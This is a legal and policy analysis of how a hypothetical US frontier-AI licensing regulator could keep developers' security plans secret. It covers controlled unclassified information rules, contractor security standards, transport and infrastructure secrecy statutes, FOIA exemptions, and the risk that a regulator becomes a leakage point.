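*Executive Order 13556* (Obama, 2010) replaced agencies' own labels with a single system for controlled unclassified information. Agencies had often hidden the old rules from the public, according to the order's text in the Federal Register (2010), so someone who received a marked document might have had no way to look up what the marking meant.

The National Archives runs the system through its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which keeps a public registry of categories, including personal data, export-controlled drawings and police files. The detailed rules are in 32 CFR Part 2002, published in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). Officials may restrict unclassified information only if it fits a category in the registry, and every category rests on a law, regulation or government-wide policy.

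Some of these laws require agencies to protect information without specifying how. This information is "CUI Basic", and the same standard controls apply to all of it. Information is "CUI Specified" if the law sets its own handling rules. Those rules are often stricter than the Basic controls, but they can also just be different. The Basic controls still apply to any aspect of handling that the law doesn't address.

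An official marks a document by putting "CUI" or "CONTROLLED" on its pages and naming the responsible agency on the first page. Where feasible, the official also gives a date or event that ends the protection. Anyone holding the document must protect its contents even if the mark is missing. Officials must not use the label to hide lawbreaking or incompetence, or to avoid embarrassment. Authorised readers who think a label is wrong can challenge it anonymously.

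Access must further a "lawful government purpose", meaning any activity that the government recognises as within its own legal authority or that of bodies such as state police. This test is far looser than need to know, and under the regulation agencies should share CUI Basic when access meets it. An official writing a report on data centres at another agency could plausibly ask for a developer's site layout.

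The regulator could use one of the registry's dissemination limits to restrict a document to a list of named people or organisations. But it may do so only for a lawful government purpose or where a law allows it, and an official who remains in serious doubt must leave the limit off. For a plan that shows how to steal a frontier model, the default should be to apply the limit.

The order is still in force. On September 2, 2026, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that they must all have a CUI programme, with a senior official in charge, staff training and yearly self-inspections. In a second notice that day, ISOO limited agencies to three narrow kinds of waiver, one of them for emergencies. Because the system rests on an executive order, a president could still revoke all of it with a signature, though the statutes behind the individual categories would remain in force.

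### Computers outside the government

When an agency shares CUI with a company, the company's computers usually have to meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version the Pentagon uses, Revision 2, has 110 requirements. For example, the company must limit users to the files they need for their job, keep logs of who did what, and make administrators prove their identity in two ways.

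The standard assumes that a leak would do "moderate" harm, which in federal usage means a serious effect but not a severe or catastrophic one. The theft of a list of ways into a frontier lab might well do more harm than that. An agency can ask for stronger protections in an agreement, and NIST has written a supplement, SP 800-172, for information that well-funded and persistent attackers want. A regulator that sent licensees any information about spies should require at least some of the protections in the supplement.

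Pentagon contractors have had to follow 800-171 since 2017, but many companies that sell to civilian agencies have had no comparable duty. A proposal of June 23, 2026 would extend the standard to them. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the agency would fill in a form for each contract to identify the CUI involved. The contractor would have to meet Revision 3 of the standard and report incidents within 72 hours, instead of the eight hours allowed in a January 2025 draft.

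The new draft also no longer requires reports of "suspected" incidents. Contractors would not have to report every false alarm, but a regulator worried about foreign intelligence services would want reports of suspicions, because a competent spy may leave no firmer evidence. The council took comments until late July, and EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff at universities, noted in August that the timing of the final rule was unclear.

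Even a final rule would cover only companies that sell to the government, so it would not apply to an AI developer merely because it held a licence. An AI regulator would have to write equivalent terms into its licences.

The regulator would also have to check whether developers followed the rules for handling this information, which the Pentagon has struggled to do with its contractors. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to replace contractors' own assurances with certificates from outside assessors, starting on November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on July 13. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, but for now they mostly assess themselves, with some government checks.

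The department blamed high costs and a shortage of assessors. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that there were only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The department then asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), and some complained that agencies marked CUI inconsistently.

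In late October a Pentagon task force outlined possible next steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The steps included clearer marking and perhaps a narrower restart of outside certification, but *CMMC Pause*, a summary of the reporting by the security company Hive Systems, stresses that none was an approved change. It also says that many of the costs contractors complained about came from the security measures themselves, which their contracts had required for years.

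Self-grading has a poor record. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined did not consistently use required controls, including two-step login. An AI regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, so it would need far fewer assessors than the Pentagon. But each assessor would have to be able to judge defences against a foreign state, and few people can. If the regulator also covered the developers' suppliers, it would soon need many more assessors, as the Pentagon does.

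### What the label cannot do

CUI gives an agency no new power to keep secrets. An agency's general authority to run its affairs is not enough to create a CUI category, and the regulation forbids agencies from citing FOIA as the basis for one.

A developer's plan would most likely fall under proprietary business information, a category based partly on the law against federal employees disclosing trade secrets. The regulator's own description of the attackers is harder to categorize because it isn't a trade secret. The regulator would need to find another category for it or have it classified, which would keep it from most of the engineers who need it.

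The CUI system also binds only federal agencies directly, and reaches outsiders through agreements or separate laws that cover them. The regulation counts licences as agreements, so a regulator could require every licensee to protect the CUI it receives, but could not add handling rules that the CUI system does not allow. A supplier with no licence or contract would have no obligation to protect CUI. If the regulator urgently had to warn such a supplier, it could include a note that the government "strongly encourages" the recipient to protect the information.

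A company's own plan, on its own computers, is not CUI. The definition excludes information that a company holds in its own systems unless it came from an agency or was created or held for one. The argument that a plan required by a licence is created "for" the regulator is weak, because any sensible lab would need a plan anyway. The regulator could try to strengthen that argument by writing a licence that put the company's copy under government control, but this might turn the copy into an agency record, which the public could request under FOIA.

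A CUI label does not exempt the regulator's copy of a document from FOIA. Officials have to judge each request by the document's contents and the law's exemptions. They may release a document to one requester and still have to protect their own copy as CUI.

The regulation creates few penalties of its own and leaves punishment to the laws behind each category, to contracts and to an agency's ordinary power to discipline staff. It also gives companies no right to sue, so a developer whose plan leaked from a careless office would need another legal basis for a claim.

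### One diagram in four places

Suppose a developer draws a diagram of the network around its model weights, showing the servers that hold them, the connections to the rest of the company, and an old maintenance link that bypasses the main login system. Four organisations end up with identical copies of the diagram.

The developer's copy is a trade secret, not CUI. The company protects it through employment contracts, its own security rules and whatever the licence requires. Stealing it for a foreign government is a serious crime, but an engineer who leaves it on a train has probably broken only the company's rules.

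The federal regulator's copy of a developer's information becomes controlled unclassified information when it arrives, assuming it fits the proprietary business category. The regulator must mark it, keep it on systems that meet federal standards and share it only for a lawful government purpose. Under the trade secrets law, an employee who discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

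**The contractor's copy** comes from the regulator, which has hired a security firm to check the diagram's accuracy. It remains CUI, and the contract should require the firm to protect it under 800-171. If the firm also runs a database on the regulator's behalf, that database counts as a federal system and must meet the stricter standards for agencies' own computers. The regulator's employees can go to prison for leaking trade secrets, but the law that makes this a crime does not generally cover a contractor's staff. If one of them leaks the diagram, the firm may lose the contract and the employee may be sued.

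The firm's inspector might also visit the lab and sketch the same network. His sketch is CUI because he made it for an agency, even though the developer's original is not.

The state agency could get its copy of the network diagram from the federal regulator or directly from the developer. If the federal regulator sends it, the two agencies should sign an agreement to protect it as CUI whenever feasible. The agreement would not by itself override the state's public records law, so a journalist could ask the state for a diagram that the federal regulator had refused to release. If the developer sends it directly, the diagram never becomes CUI and only state law protects it. In California, SB 53's exemption for incident reports and risk summaries might not cover a network diagram sent separately.

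A thief needs only one of the four copies of the diagram, and the rules are weakest for the two copies furthest from the people who drew it. The regulator could avoid most of this risk by letting its contractor and the state read the diagram at the developer's office. Otherwise, it would need a statute that protects the diagram no matter who holds it.

### Categories that go further

Congress has written such statutes for transport and chemical plants, and a different kind for critical infrastructure. All three categories of information are also CUI when agencies hold them, but each statute adds powers that the general CUI system lacks.

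| Category | Who is bound | What triggers protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Security Information (SSI) | Transport operators, their staff and contractors, officials, and others with authorised access | The information falls into a category set by regulation, such as a security plan, or officials find that its release would harm transport security |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) | Anyone with a need to know, and anyone else who gets hold of what they should realise is CVI | A chemical facility or the government produced it under the federal chemical security programme |
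| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) | Federal officials, and the state and local agencies and contractors that receive it | A company voluntarily gives it to DHS and asks for protection |

#### Transport

SSI is the closest of the three to what an AI licensing regime needs. An airline's security programme is SSI even in the airline's own files. Government warnings about threats to aircraft are SSI too, so one set of rules covers information passing in either direction. Airlines can share SSI with employees who need it, even if they have no security clearance, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can fine those who disclose it.

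However, officials can stretch the category. In July 2003 the TSA sent air marshals an unencrypted text message cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas, shortly after warning them of a possible hijacking plot. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, thought the cancellation was dangerous and told a reporter. The TSA restored the missions after an outcry in Congress. It later fired MacLean for disclosing sensitive security information (SSI), although nobody had marked the message as such.

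In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him, by seven votes to two. Whistleblower law protected his disclosure unless a law specifically prohibited it, and the court held that the TSA's regulation did not count as a law. The statute behind it only required the agency to write rules. An AI secrecy law that left the details to a regulator could have the same result, which would help whistleblowers but make it harder for the regulator to keep something like a floor plan secret. It would be better for Congress to decide openly what employees may disclose and to whom.

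In 2014, a congressional committee's staff found that the TSA had misused the "sensitive security information" (SSI) label more widely. Officials had released some information over the objections of the agency's SSI office and withheld other information inconsistently. Congress had already forbidden the agency to use the label to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. An AI law would need the same ban and someone outside the regulator to enforce it.

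#### Critical infrastructure

PCII works in almost the opposite way. Congress created it in 2002 because companies would not tell the government about weaknesses that might later come up in a lawsuit. If a company submits such information in good faith, nobody may use it directly against the company in a civil case without the company's consent. A state that receives PCII may not release it under its own records law, which fills the gap in the fourth copy of the diagram. A federal official who knowingly discloses PCII can go to prison for up to a year.

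The protection for critical infrastructure information (PCII) covers only the government's copy. Santa Clara County, California, submitted its digital map of land parcels to the Department of Homeland Security, which accepted it as PCII. The county then refused to give the map to an open-government group. A state appeals court ruled against the county in 2009 because the law restricts those who receive PCII from the government, not those who submit it.

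A licensing regime could hardly use PCII for its main purpose, because the statute's definition of "voluntary" excludes information that a company submits as a basis for a licensing or permitting decision, or during regulatory proceedings. This rules out the security plan that a developer must file to get its licence. PCII might still cover other submissions, such as a developer's warning to DHS about a weakness in a chip that many companies use. Companies trust PCII because the rules also restrict its use for other regulatory purposes without the submitter's consent, but a regulator would find that restriction frustrating.

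#### Chemical plants

Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) came from a security regulator, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). From 2007, DHS required high-risk chemical facilities to assess their weaknesses and file a security plan, which was CVI whether the company or the government held it. Only people with training and a need to know could read it. In enforcement proceedings, the government had to treat the plans as if they were classified, so a company could contest a penalty without exposing its defences.

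Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. CISA, which ran it for DHS, could no longer inspect about 3,200 facilities or require new plans from them. Two years later Congress had still not revived the programme.

After the lapse, the CVI regulation stayed on the books and the stored plans were as useful to a terrorist as before, but the authority for the secrecy rules had expired along with the authority to inspect. CISA could still protect its own copies under other laws, such as the one on trade secrets, and a federal savings statute preserves penalties for leaks before the expiry. But a consultant who leaked an old plan afterwards would have a good argument that nobody could fine him. CISA kept the database that held the plans, and hackers broke into it in January 2024.

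An AI licensing law might well have an expiry date too, since Congress would be regulating a technology that changes every few months, but its secrecy clause should not expire with the rest. The law should also require the regulator to return or destroy the plans within a few months of losing its power to inspect, because it would then have little reason to keep them.

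## Whether a security plan can be kept from freedom-of-information requests

No federal statute specifically exempts AI licensees' security plans from FOIA, so if a journalist requested one, the regulator would have to find an exemption for every part it wanted to withhold. It could probably withhold the network diagrams and the results of break-in tests. It would have more trouble withholding documents it wrote itself, such as inspection letters, which can be just as useful to a thief.

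If the agency refuses, the journalist can appeal to a more senior official and then sue. He can usually choose between the federal court in Washington and the one where he lives or works. The choice matters because appeals courts disagree about what some exemptions cover.

### The security exemption that agencies lost

Until 2011 the regulator would have relied on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of these cases, extended the exemption to records that were mainly internal and whose release would help people get around the law. Lawyers called this "High 2", to distinguish it from "Low 2", which covered matters such as parking spaces and sick leave. Agencies used High 2 to withhold security information for thirty years.

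Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound, asked the Navy for data and maps on the explosives it stored at a base there. The Navy refused because it thought disclosure would threaten the base and its neighbours. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal personnel rules and practices. In *Milner v. Department of Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for Milner by eight votes to one, because the exemption covers only records about human resources and the data and maps were not about that.

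Milner still did not get the maps. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Congress responded to the ruling with a law that lets the Defense Department withhold "critical infrastructure security information", and the military labeled the maps as such. A civilian regulator can't use that law. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* told other agencies to check which records they could withhold under the remaining exemptions.

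### Records that are classified or that a statute protects

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified, and judges seldom overrule officials about whether disclosure would be dangerous. In March 2025 a New York court accepted that naming countries that were bad at sharing information with the United States could cause serious damage to national security (Heise and Huff, *FOIA Court Case Update*, 2026). In April 2026 a Washington judge let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to add foreign companies to its export blacklist, partly because they would reveal what American intelligence can collect (FOIA Advisor, *Court opinions*, 2026). Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official reviews it personally.

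The exemption's weak point is that the government usually cannot classify a company's own plan.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects from disclosure. According to a Department of Energy decision, that statute must leave officials no discretion over withholding, give particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of records. If it was passed after late October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number.

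The NRC withholds Safeguards Information in this way. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Safeguards information*, refers directly to Exemption 3 and lists security plans among the things it protects. Congress passed the section in June 1980, after the Virginia Sunshine Alliance had asked the NRC for records, and the trial court in *Virginia Sunshine Alliance v. NRC* (1981) applied it to those requests. On appeal, *Virginia Sunshine Alliance v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981) upheld the withholding, the first under the section, even though the NRC had not sent Congress a report to justify it.

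An agency without such a statute cannot use Exemption 3, and an agency with one can withhold only what its wording covers. According to FOIA Advisor, a judge in March 2026 rejected the FBI's use of a law that protects child witnesses in "criminal proceedings", because the records came from a state court and the judge read the phrase as covering only federal proceedings. Congress has readily passed such statutes for other subjects. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists laws that keep secret the locations of vulnerable caves, the findings of building-collapse investigators and the names of certain pesticide producers. A few existing laws might protect parts of an AI regulator's files, such as CISA 2015 for threat information that companies share, but none covers a whole security plan.

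### Confidential business information

The plan's protection would therefore depend mostly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the D.C. Circuit counts something as a trade secret under FOIA only if it is directly linked to making a product. A recipe for training a model would qualify, but the floor plan of a data centre probably would not, even though the company could sue under other trade secret laws if someone stole it.

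That leaves the second half, which covers commercial or financial information that comes from a "person" (which includes a company) and is confidential.

#### What "confidential" means

In 1974 the D.C. Circuit decided that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied it. A later case about nuclear safety changed the test for information given voluntarily. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and utilities reported their mishaps to it frankly. The institute gave copies of the reports to the NRC on the understanding that the NRC would not pass them on. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, then asked the NRC for them.

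In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit ruled that the NRC could withhold safety reports that a nuclear industry group had given it voluntarily. Information that a company volunteered was confidential if the company did not customarily release it to the public. Information that the government demanded still had to meet the stricter test from *National Parks v. Morton* (1974). This created an odd incentive, because an agency could promise more secrecy if it requested information than if it required it. A security plan that a developer had to file to get its licence would have faced the stricter test.

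In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the harder test, which required the owner of information to show substantial competitive harm. The case arose after the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked how much money each shop took in food stamps. According to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Judges in Washington have since applied much the same standard to compulsory filings as to voluntary ones.

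A developer that guards its plan properly should easily be able to show that it keeps the plan confidential. The Department of Justice's guide lists evidence that has persuaded courts, including confidentiality agreements, restrictive markings, secure networks and access only for those who need to know. But the evidence has to be about the particular company, so a regulator would need separate evidence for each licensee. In March 2026 a judge ruled on the Washington Post's request for crash data that carmakers had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. According to FOIA Advisor's summary, Tesla's software versions and crash narratives stayed secret because Tesla had filed its own account of how it treats them. The agency lost on the other manufacturers' data because it had little evidence beyond their requests for confidentiality.

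#### Whether the government has to promise

The Supreme Court left open whether an assurance of privacy is essential, because the government had clearly given one in that case. Most judges in Washington, D.C. treat an assurance as one factor among several. Courts elsewhere have tended to assume that the exemption requires one and then find that the agency gave it, sometimes by implication. Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required* quotes a judge's observation that no court had yet denied protection to private information because an assurance was missing. In its training slides, the Department of Justice tells agencies to consider both conditions anyway, as sound practice.

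If an agency tells companies that it will publish what they file, they cannot later claim that the material is confidential. Even a standard warning can undermine such a claim. In 2021 a California judge held that farm loan forms gave borrowers no assurance of confidentiality, because merely mentioning FOIA had warned them that disclosure was possible. General statements about openness do less damage. According to Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that broad promises of "transparency" did not destroy a company's expectation of privacy.

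An AI regulator could settle the matter for its licensees by promising, in one sentence of its rules, to keep security plans private. It should also check the small print on its filing forms.

#### Whether a security plan is "commercial"

Whether a security plan counts as "commercial" is now the riskier question for developers. The D.C. Circuit reads the term broadly, but it tightened the test in a case about companies that supplied the government with an execution drug. Writing for the court, Judge Pillard (2023) held that the information itself must serve a commercial function or have a commercial nature, and that it is not enough that its release would cost someone money.

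The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, went further in July 2025 and ordered the release of federal contractors' reports on the race and sex of their staff. According to Heise and Huff, the court defines information as commercial if a company made it to be bought and sold, or if it pertains to business or trade, as sales figures, profits and inventories do.

A requester could argue that a security plan is not commercial, since a licensee writes it to meet a government requirement, not to sell it, just as contractors counted their staff because the government told them to. Older rulings on compliance programmes differ. In 2018 one judge thought that a company's programme was commercial, but in 2021 another was not persuaded that Volkswagen's was. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Sixth Circuit let the Tennessee Valley Authority withhold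 details of an insurance policy but found that some papers about industry groups, from the same set of records, were not commercial.

The developer still has the better argument. A headcount reveals little about how a company makes its money, whereas a security plan describes the computers that hold its main product, the people who run them and the suppliers the company depends on. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) records that in August 2026 a Washington court let the Agriculture Department withhold parts of a production plan that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for a "climate-friendly" beef label. Tyson's plan is fairly similar to one filed for a licence. But most frontier developers are in California, and so are many of the people who might ask for their plans.

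### Law-enforcement records

Exemption 7 covers records that an agency compiled for law enforcement, including civil enforcement, if their release would cause one of six harms. Three are relevant here. Exemption 7(A) applies if release would interfere with enforcement proceedings, 7(E) if it would reveal techniques, procedures or guidelines that could help people evade the law, and 7(F) if it could endanger someone's life or physical safety.

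Agencies have relied on this exemption since *Milner*, with some success. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let a federal agency withhold emergency plans and flood maps for two dams on the Rio Grande, because preventing an attack on a dam counts as law enforcement. An AI regulator could argue that preventing theft of model weights is law enforcement too.

But a plan that a developer routinely files to get a licence was not obviously compiled to enforce anything, and judges have recently pressed agencies on similar points. In June 2025 one doubted that security measures for moving a prisoner to court were techniques for an investigation or prosecution. In March 2026 the same court accepted that much of the material could be withheld, after the government explained how the details revealed general procedures, though FOIA Advisor quotes the court's complaint that the Justice Department still would not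 engage with the text. In another case that month, a Wisconsin judge was sceptical that criminals read released records to learn how to avoid detection. An AI regulator would have a better answer to that doubt, because foreign intelligence services certainly do study released records.

Courts also disagree about how likely the evasion must be. In March 2026, a Washington judge declined to follow the Eighth Circuit, which requires an actual expectation of harm. According to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*, a judge ruled only partly for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in October 2026, in a case about whether the exemption covers "data cards" that describe the agency's AI models.

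### Harm, and the parts that do no harm

Since 2016, an agency may withhold a record that fits an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits disclosure. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2022) decided that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the commercial and financial interests of the company that filed the information.

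The worst result of a leaked plan might be that a hostile state steals a model and uses it to attack a power grid. Under the Second Circuit's reading, Exemption 4 is not about that kind of harm, so the agency would have to argue that the developer would lose its customers because of the theft. This is true and easy to show for the parts of a plan that matter most. A California court has taken the simpler view that loss of privacy is itself the harm.

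Judges want an agency's reasons for withholding records to be specific. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in the Tesla case, the agency could not establish what damage would follow from releasing data on the conditions in which the cars' driver-assistance systems are meant to work. A month earlier, another judge found the same agency's reasons for withholding papers on distracted driving so generic that the judge ordered the papers released without giving the agency a second chance to explain.

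An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The Department of Justice's *Rudometkin v. United States* (2025) covers a D.C. Circuit case in which officials had sworn that they reviewed the papers line by line and could release nothing more. The court still reversed on that point. So an agency can't withhold an entire security plan as exempt without reviewing its contents for parts it can release.

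The duty to separate releasable material from exempt material is hard to apply when items that are harmless alone reveal something sensitive together. In the plan with four lines about a developer's weights, a judge might look at the rule that two managers approve every copy, see nothing dangerous and order its release. In 2005 the NRC set up a task force on this problem, and NRC staff reported on how far the agency could withhold harmless pieces because of the "mosaic" they form. Courts have accepted mosaic arguments mainly from national security officials. A regulator making one under Exemption 4 would have to give the judge a sealed statement explaining what all the pieces reveal together and which piece completes the mosaic.

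### Notice to the company, and suits to block release

Companies get a warning before an agency releases their information. President Reagan required this by executive order in 1987, and each agency has its own rule for doing it. Under the NRC's rule, a company marks the passages it considers exempt when it files them, and the marks expire after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period. When someone requests the passages, the NRC normally tells the company, which has 30 calendar days to send a detailed objection. If the company misses the deadline, the NRC treats it as having no objection.

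If officials decide to release the passages anyway, they must send the company their reasons and wait at least another 30 days, during which the company can sue. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit, and it dates from *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), in which the carmaker tried to stop the release of reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. A company could still argue that some other law forbade the release.

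That other law is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which punishes federal employees who leak business secrets. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. If that is still right, an official who finds that a security plan falls under the exemption must withhold it. *Argus Leader* has since broadened the exemption, and it is unclear whether the act's coverage expanded too. The Ninth Circuit noted the question in 2022 but did not decide it. Baker Botts also points out that the act forbids only disclosures "not authorized by law", so a new AI transparency statute could authorise disclosures that the act now prohibits.

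The judge in a reverse-FOIA suit mostly reviews the record the agency had when it made its decision. A developer that sends a careless objection within its 30 days may therefore lose a case it should have won. Carelessly marking material as confidential can also hurt the developer. In March 2026, in a dispute over chemical contamination, a Washington court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to add to the record the forms in which a company had first tried to justify its confidentiality claims, so that the court could judge how the agency had treated them.

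### Four records on one desk

Suppose the regulator holds four records about the developer whose old maintenance link bypasses its main login system. A reporter requests all four under current law, which includes no statute on AI security plans.

| Record | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full security plan | Officials withhold layouts, settings and test results, and release the general commitments | High in Washington, moderate in California |
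| Inspector's letter finding faults | Officials release it with the technical passages blacked out, and have to release more after the repair | Moderate |
| Minutes of a threat briefing | Officials withhold them if they are classified, and otherwise release a good part | High if classified, low if not |
| Blank template for security plans | Officials release it | High |

The plan came from the developer, which keeps it secret, and a thief could use it to ruin the business. If the regulator's rules promise confidentiality, the only real dispute is whether the plan is commercial. The chance of keeping the dangerous parts secret is perhaps 90% before a judge in Washington and 70–80% before one in California. The released version would contain chapter titles and sentences that the developer has already published under state law.

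The letter is a harder case because the regulator wrote it. Suppose it reads: "The maintenance link at the north site bypasses the login system. We told you in March to close it. On June 9 it was still open." Exemption 4 can cover information that a company supplied and an official recorded. The Ninth Circuit once applied it to government inspectors' notes on a company's raisins, including their colour and sugar content. The first sentence can therefore probably be withheld. The second and third are less likely to qualify because they are the regulator's own account of its dealings with the company, and in 1999 the federal trial court in Washington refused to extend the exemption to an audit that was the government's own analysis. Those sentences are embarrassing, but the same court has held that embarrassment and damage to reputation do not make information commercial.

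The regulator could withhold the rest of the letter under 7(A) while it was deciding on a penalty, but not after the case closed. It could also classify the letter, but then the engineer who has to close the link might not be allowed to read it.

Properly classified minutes of a briefing are the easiest of the four to withhold. But many developers want the regulator to strip out the source so that uncleared engineers can attend, and Exemption 1, for classified information, does not cover the minutes of that meeting. Exemption 4 covers only what the developer's staff said in reply, because the government's warning did not come from a company. Exemption 5, for the government's internal deliberations, seldom applies when outsiders are in the room. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit allowed it for private parties who shared a legal case with the Justice Department, but a briefing on spies involves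 no such case.

The remaining exemptions are 7(E), if the minutes reveal how investigators work, and the privacy exemptions for names. Even the protection of names is uncertain. In May 2025 the Fifth Circuit ordered the State Department to identify mid-level staff who had worked on climate policy, but in March 2026 a Washington judge protected the names of 35 health officials who had received threats. A regulator that wants to warn many people without creating a public record should therefore record very little in the minutes.

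The blank template contains nothing from any company and is not about personnel. If it only has headings such as "describe how you restrict access to the weights", the regulator should publish it without waiting for a request. That might change if the file also included instructions on how inspectors score the answers. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Upholds IRS Use of FOIA Exemptions* (2026) reports an Alabama ruling that let the IRS use exemptions 7(A) and 7(E) to withhold its guidance to staff who examine a pandemic tax credit. The regulator could withhold a scoring guide on similar grounds, but it would have to separate the guide from the headings.

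### Whether a licensing law should have its own exemption

Congress could remove most of this doubt by writing an Exemption 3 clause into any AI licensing law. The security plan already has good odds of being withheld, so the clause would help it only slightly. It would help the inspector's letter and the unclassified minutes far more, because a statute can protect a type of information no matter who wrote it. The IRS already has similar protection. The Department of Justice's *Grand Marina Invs. v. IRS* (2025) covers a case in which the agency relied on a law that protects its standards for choosing which tax returns to audit.

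A clause would also spare the regulator several arguments in court. Officials would not have to prove foreseeable harm, because the 2016 amendment does not apply that requirement to Exemption 3. In the case about the export blacklist, the judge took the view that an agency need not separate out the harmless parts of a record that falls under Exemption 3. Developers would know before filing that their plans could be withheld, and would probably file franker ones.

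A regulator might also release a security plan by accident. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit limited courts' power to make a requester give back records that an agency had released by mistake. A few months later a judge still let the federal firearms bureau recover some. Heise and Huff explain that the judge distinguished the earlier case partly because a statute independently prohibited disclosure of most of the material. An appeal is pending. If the ruling survives, a regulator with an Exemption 3 clause would have some chance of retrieving the plan, though that would help little if the recipient had already posted it.

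The objection to a broad clause is that it would hide failures by both the company and its regulator, and there is good evidence for this. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a passengers' group asked the Federal Aviation Administration for Boeing's submissions so that independent experts could check the repairs. The agency withheld most of the technical material under Exemption 4 alone, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023). *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, a 2024 essay in Michigan Law Review Online, argues that *Argus Leader* has made it easier for firms to conceal damaging information, including failures of agency oversight. A blanket clause would remove the remaining limits on withholding.

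Regulators have also used such statutes for their own convenience. FAS's *Controls on Unclassified Info Invoked to Evade FOIA* describes how the Department of Energy lost a FOIA ruling over safety records for a test reactor, then decided that parts of the records were a protected kind of nuclear information. It had not treated anything about that reactor as protected in this way since 1992. FAS saw no particular reason to doubt the department's good faith, because the records described severe accidents, but an agency that has just lost a case should not be able to change the rules so easily. The Securities and Exchange Commission has gone to court to withhold records of an information breach inside its own offices, and Jarvis (2026) covers the appeal in *'Flawed' Ruling Let SEC Hide Breach Records, DC Circ. Told*. An AI regulator that lost a developer's security plan would be tempted to withhold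 the records of that loss too.

The clause matters most for papers the regulator wrote, which would also show whether it was doing its job. The clause should therefore be narrow, but it is still worth having. Section 147 is a decent model because it protects detailed security measures and requires a finding of danger, rather than protecting "all information submitted under this Act". An AI version should state that officials must still release the harmless parts of a record, since a court may otherwise excuse them from doing so. If officials label a record as protected only after someone requests it, a senior official should have to sign a justification and a judge should be able to read the record in private.

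The law should also make the regulator publish a few facts about every inspection on a fixed timetable: its date, how many serious faults the inspectors found, and how many the developer repaired on time. The regulator could delay publication until the developer had repaired the faults, but for no more than perhaps six months. Otherwise the worst-defended company would get the longest secrecy. In the invented case, readers would learn that a serious fault reported in March was still unrepaired in June, but not that it was a maintenance link at the north site.

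## The regulator as a point of leakage

A FOIA exemption lets officials refuse to hand over a security plan, but it doesn't stop a spy from breaking into the regulator's computers or an employee from taking the file home. If such things happen often enough, making developers file their plans could make the model weights easier to steal. The argument has four steps:

1. Each copy of a plan gives thieves another target.
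2. The regulator has a copy from every licensee, so one theft there could yield all of them.
3. Hackers often break into government systems, and some of them work for foreign states.
4. A developer that files its plan may therefore end up less secure, although the purpose of filing was to check its security.

The Congressional Research Service similarly warned in July 2026 that the June executive order could create a target by concentrating model details and threat data in federal systems. That order is voluntary and collects much less than a licensing regime would. Banks had made the same complaint a year earlier, when SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's association, and three other trade groups described agency systems in a letter to the Treasury as "concentrated repositories of sensitive information on multiple regulated entities". Banks have an obvious interest in telling their regulators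 less, but one of those regulators had just lost about 148,000 emails.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because an inspection may remove more risk than the extra copy adds. Whether it does depends on how likely the regulator is to lose the copy and whether the regulator needs a copy.

### What intruders have taken

The closest parallel to a leak from an AI regulator is the break-in at CISA's database of chemical plants, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. An intruder reached a device connected to it on January 23, 2024. CISA noticed three days later and took the system offline. In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) said the tool held site security plans, assessments of each plant's weaknesses, surveys of its chemicals, and personal details of staff and visitors whom officials had checked for terrorist links. Some of this information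 dated from 2007.

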